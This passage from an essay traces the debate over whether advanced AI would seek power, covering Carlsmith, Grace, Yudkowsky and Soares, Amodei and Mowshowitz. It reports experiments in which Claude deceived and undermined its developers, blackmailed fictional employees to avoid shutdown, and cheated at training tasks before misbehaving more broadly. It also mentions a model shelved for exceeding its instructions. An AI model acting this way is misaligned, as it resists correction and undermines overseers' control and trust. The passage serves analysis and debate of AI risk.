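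100*p* − 60(1 − *p*) − 30.

At even odds that is −10, so she stays honest. At 99% it is about 68, so she steals. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument assumed something like the second case, a superintelligence that could take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI would be unlikely to fail and could pick whichever method it minded least.

This is still an expected utility calculation, but the result depends on what the employee values and what she can get away with, and the coherence argument specifies neither. Societies address both to prevent theft, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it difficult. Developers can likewise shape an AI's motives and limit its options.

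### Pseudo-agents

Katja Grace argued in 2021 that coherence pushes agents to become more goal-directed. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she asked whether that push would be strong enough to matter. She used "pseudo-agent" to mean anything that tends to bring about a goal without being a utility maximizer. All real agents, including people, are pseudo-agents because perfect maximization takes too much computation.

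Pseudo-agents vary widely in how closely they resemble maximizers. An ordinary thermostat is a very weak pseudo-agent. A better thermostat might open and close the windows. One much closer to a maximizer would upgrade your house, pay for research and build a mining empire, all to keep your room at 68 degrees. At the weak end, Grace imagined a household robot with a vast number of rules for what to do in each situation. It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to tidy or having any reason to make itself more coherent.

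She expected customers to prefer something well short of the mining empire. If maximizers do terrible things whenever their goals are slightly wrong, they will also do many smaller things their owners don't want. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in surprising ways. Companies might still build more goal-directed systems than would be best for society, because others would bear some of the harm.

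Grace also doubted that an incoherent agent would reliably fix itself. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices an inconsistency involving oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, but likes bananas as much as oranges and oranges as much as pears.

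Grace also disputed Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile. He had argued that if designers left out a single value, such as the dislike of boredom, a machine might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replied that a program trained on photographs of faces hardly ever leaves out the nose, though a child drawing from memory may. She accepted that this comparison fails if training produces an AI that only pretends to share our values, because its real values could then be almost anything.

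OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which exceeded its instructions, gives Grace's economic argument some support. But she also thought that AI systems would rarely do anything shocking in a world of weak pseudo-agents, which is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face.

### The position that did not soften

Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded by any of this. In 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had also co-written the 2016 model of an AI that strips a region of its resources. The book's title gives nearly its whole thesis. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Book Review* that "it" means superintelligence built with anything close to current techniques, under anything like present conditions. Mowshowitz would add "probably" before "dies".

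The book starts from how developers now make AI, which is to grow a model through training rather than write its behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting model to have "weird, strange, alien preferences" (quoted in Prometheus Root's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) and to pursue them until people are extinct. This differs from the picture of a machine given one badly worded goal, but the conclusion is the same as before. Lawfare observes that Yudkowsky's pessimism has stayed stable since 2022 while AI has changed a great deal.

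In her review, *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book more up to date than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent. In a later comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the review, she argued that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first AGI is radically different from earlier systems. If she is right, the book still needs the sudden jump that Christiano and Grace had dropped. Developers have so far had many chances to discover misbehaviour in weaker models, but discovering it doesn't guarantee that they can fix it. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly doubt that their strongest models can be released safely.

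### Amodei's version and the replies to it

In January 2026 Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay that rejects both complacency and the classic argument. According to Amodei, pessimists reason that a model trained on many different tasks will learn to seek power everywhere, because power helps with nearly all of them. He calls this "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people have mistaken for proof.

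He objects most to the hidden assumption that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow, coherent goal. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that a model learns a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from its pretraining text. Later training seems mostly to select among those characters, and can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

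Amodei still finds the danger serious, because models develop strange behaviours for many reasons and some of these behaviours will be persistent, focused and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or decide that people deserve extinction for how they treat animals. It might also seek power because it has learned the personality of someone who enjoys power. He also does not expect good AIs to keep bad ones in check reliably, since companies use similar training methods and their models may all fail in the same way.

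Amodei runs Anthropic, and his conclusion suits the company. Anthropic can keep building AI if the danger is real but manageable through better training and testing, but it should stop if Yudkowsky is right. That is a reason to examine Amodei's argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. A company that only wanted to reassure its customers would also be unlikely to publish a list of ways its product might kill them.

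In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz accused Amodei of attacking a straw man. He quoted Yudkowsky as saying that the paperclip maximizer has one goal only because that is easier to explain. Suppose an AI values each paperclip at 1 and each staple at 2, and can make a million of either from a tonne of steel. It would want more steel, as it would if it valued only paperclips, and adding a hundred other products wouldn't change that.

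Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals is irrelevant here, but it still matters what the goals are. If the same AI counts stealing a tonne of steel as a loss of 3 million, it won't steal any, because the most it could gain is 2 million. Humanlike motives may include many objections of this sort, which Carlsmith calls inhibitions. Mowshowitz replies that an AI that followed strict moral rules would still find power useful and would gather it within the rules, perhaps by buying all the steel on the market.

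He also predicts that a sufficiently advanced AI will "get over" its psychological complexity, which he regards as a way of coping with limited abilities. In an online discussion of the essay, one of Amodei's critics argued that an AI with no tendency to seek power wouldn't be powerful enough to do what people want, and that even if it were, somebody else could build a more powerful AI that did seek power. Another reader replied that a programming agent could understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing the software and still just write the code, because training had shaped it to write code, not to maximize the probability that the code exists. The reader accepted that an AI that seeks power might be stronger, but said that whether people would be reckless enough to build one is a separate question.

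Amodei's evidence comes from present models and Mowshowitz's prediction concerns much stronger ones, so we can't yet tell from the experiments who is right. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that Amodei had reversed the burden of proof by asking for definitive evidence of disaster before a company changes course. Amodei does say that a credible risk is enough to justify considerable sacrifices, and he supports laws requiring companies to disclose their safety testing, but he wants stronger evidence before governments go much further.

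### From ideal agents to written characters

Researchers used to study power-seeking mainly by proving theorems about ideal agents, such as the theorem about optimal policies. They can now train a model and see what it does. In one experiment that Amodei describes, Anthropic gave Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil, and Claude deceived and undermined Anthropic's employees. In another, Claude learned that it was about to be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its shutdown. Models from other developers often did the same.

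A third experiment is harder to explain with the older models. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating worked. Claude cheated, then began to misbehave in unrelated ways, apparently because it had concluded that it was a bad person. Researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments. An agent that cared only about its score should behave much the same with or without permission, since cheating earns the same reward either way. But permission makes a difference if the model is learning what sort of character it has.

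Critics say that experiments like the first two entrap the model by making bad behaviour the logical response. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. The cheating experiment supports him because it used Anthropic's real training environments.

Companies have also changed how they write down what they want from their models. Anthropic's constitution, which it uses throughout Claude's later training, might once have been a list of permitted and forbidden acts. The January 2026 version mostly describes values, explains the reasons for them, and encourages Claude to think of itself as a particular kind of ethical person. Amodei hoped that by the end of 2026 Claude would almost never go against the spirit of the constitution.

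OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which organised its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped many detailed style rules, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It treats faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation, while Anthropic puts more weight on Claude's own character.

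Both documents respond to a problem described by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, that nobody can write a complete contract. They will be useful only if a model's character affects how it pursues its goals, and not if intelligence and a goal are enough to produce power-seeking. But a document describes only the character a company wants, so Anthropic also examines the calculations inside its models to find out whether training has produced that character or just a good imitation.

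### Criticism or language models

Language models can't have started the move away from the maximizer, because the main criticisms came first. Shah and Garfinkel made theirs in 2018, and Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. Garfinkel also questioned the classic arguments in a long podcast interview. It came out in the summer of 2020, just after GPT-3, but he says in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he had recorded it about a year earlier.

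Machine learning did influence these critics, as Garfinkel's examples of faces and helicopters show. Carlsmith's report came out after GPT-3, but it mentions such systems mainly as ones whose ability to plan was unclear. He said he changed the argument because of earlier critics. His second revision, in 2025, also came from thinking harder about incentives rather than from a new experiment.

Language models had more influence on what replaced the maximizer. Drexler wrote in 2023 that they had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated", and they made him take general agents more seriously. Amodei's account of inherited characters would have been close to guesswork in 2018, when no model could keep up a character for a whole conversation.

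Some people, including Carlsmith, deny that much has changed. He thinks the basic argument was always that powerful agents with bad objectives would have reasons to disempower people, and that utility functions were never essential to it. This fairly describes what many people believed, but it doesn't fully answer Garfinkel's warning about drift, since Carlsmith doubled his own estimate of the risk within about a year of abandoning the old model. The newer arguments are less open to that warning in one respect, because they make a testable prediction. They imply that trained models will sometimes misbehave in ways their developers didn't intend, and researchers could have looked for such behaviour and found none.

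In January 2019, before GPT-2 was released, Ngo considered a similar explanation in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. He suggested that readers might have misunderstood the original arguments, or that their proponents might have stressed the wrong parts. He thought the other explanations he considered would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, and he would have been surprised if any single one accounted for most of the shift.
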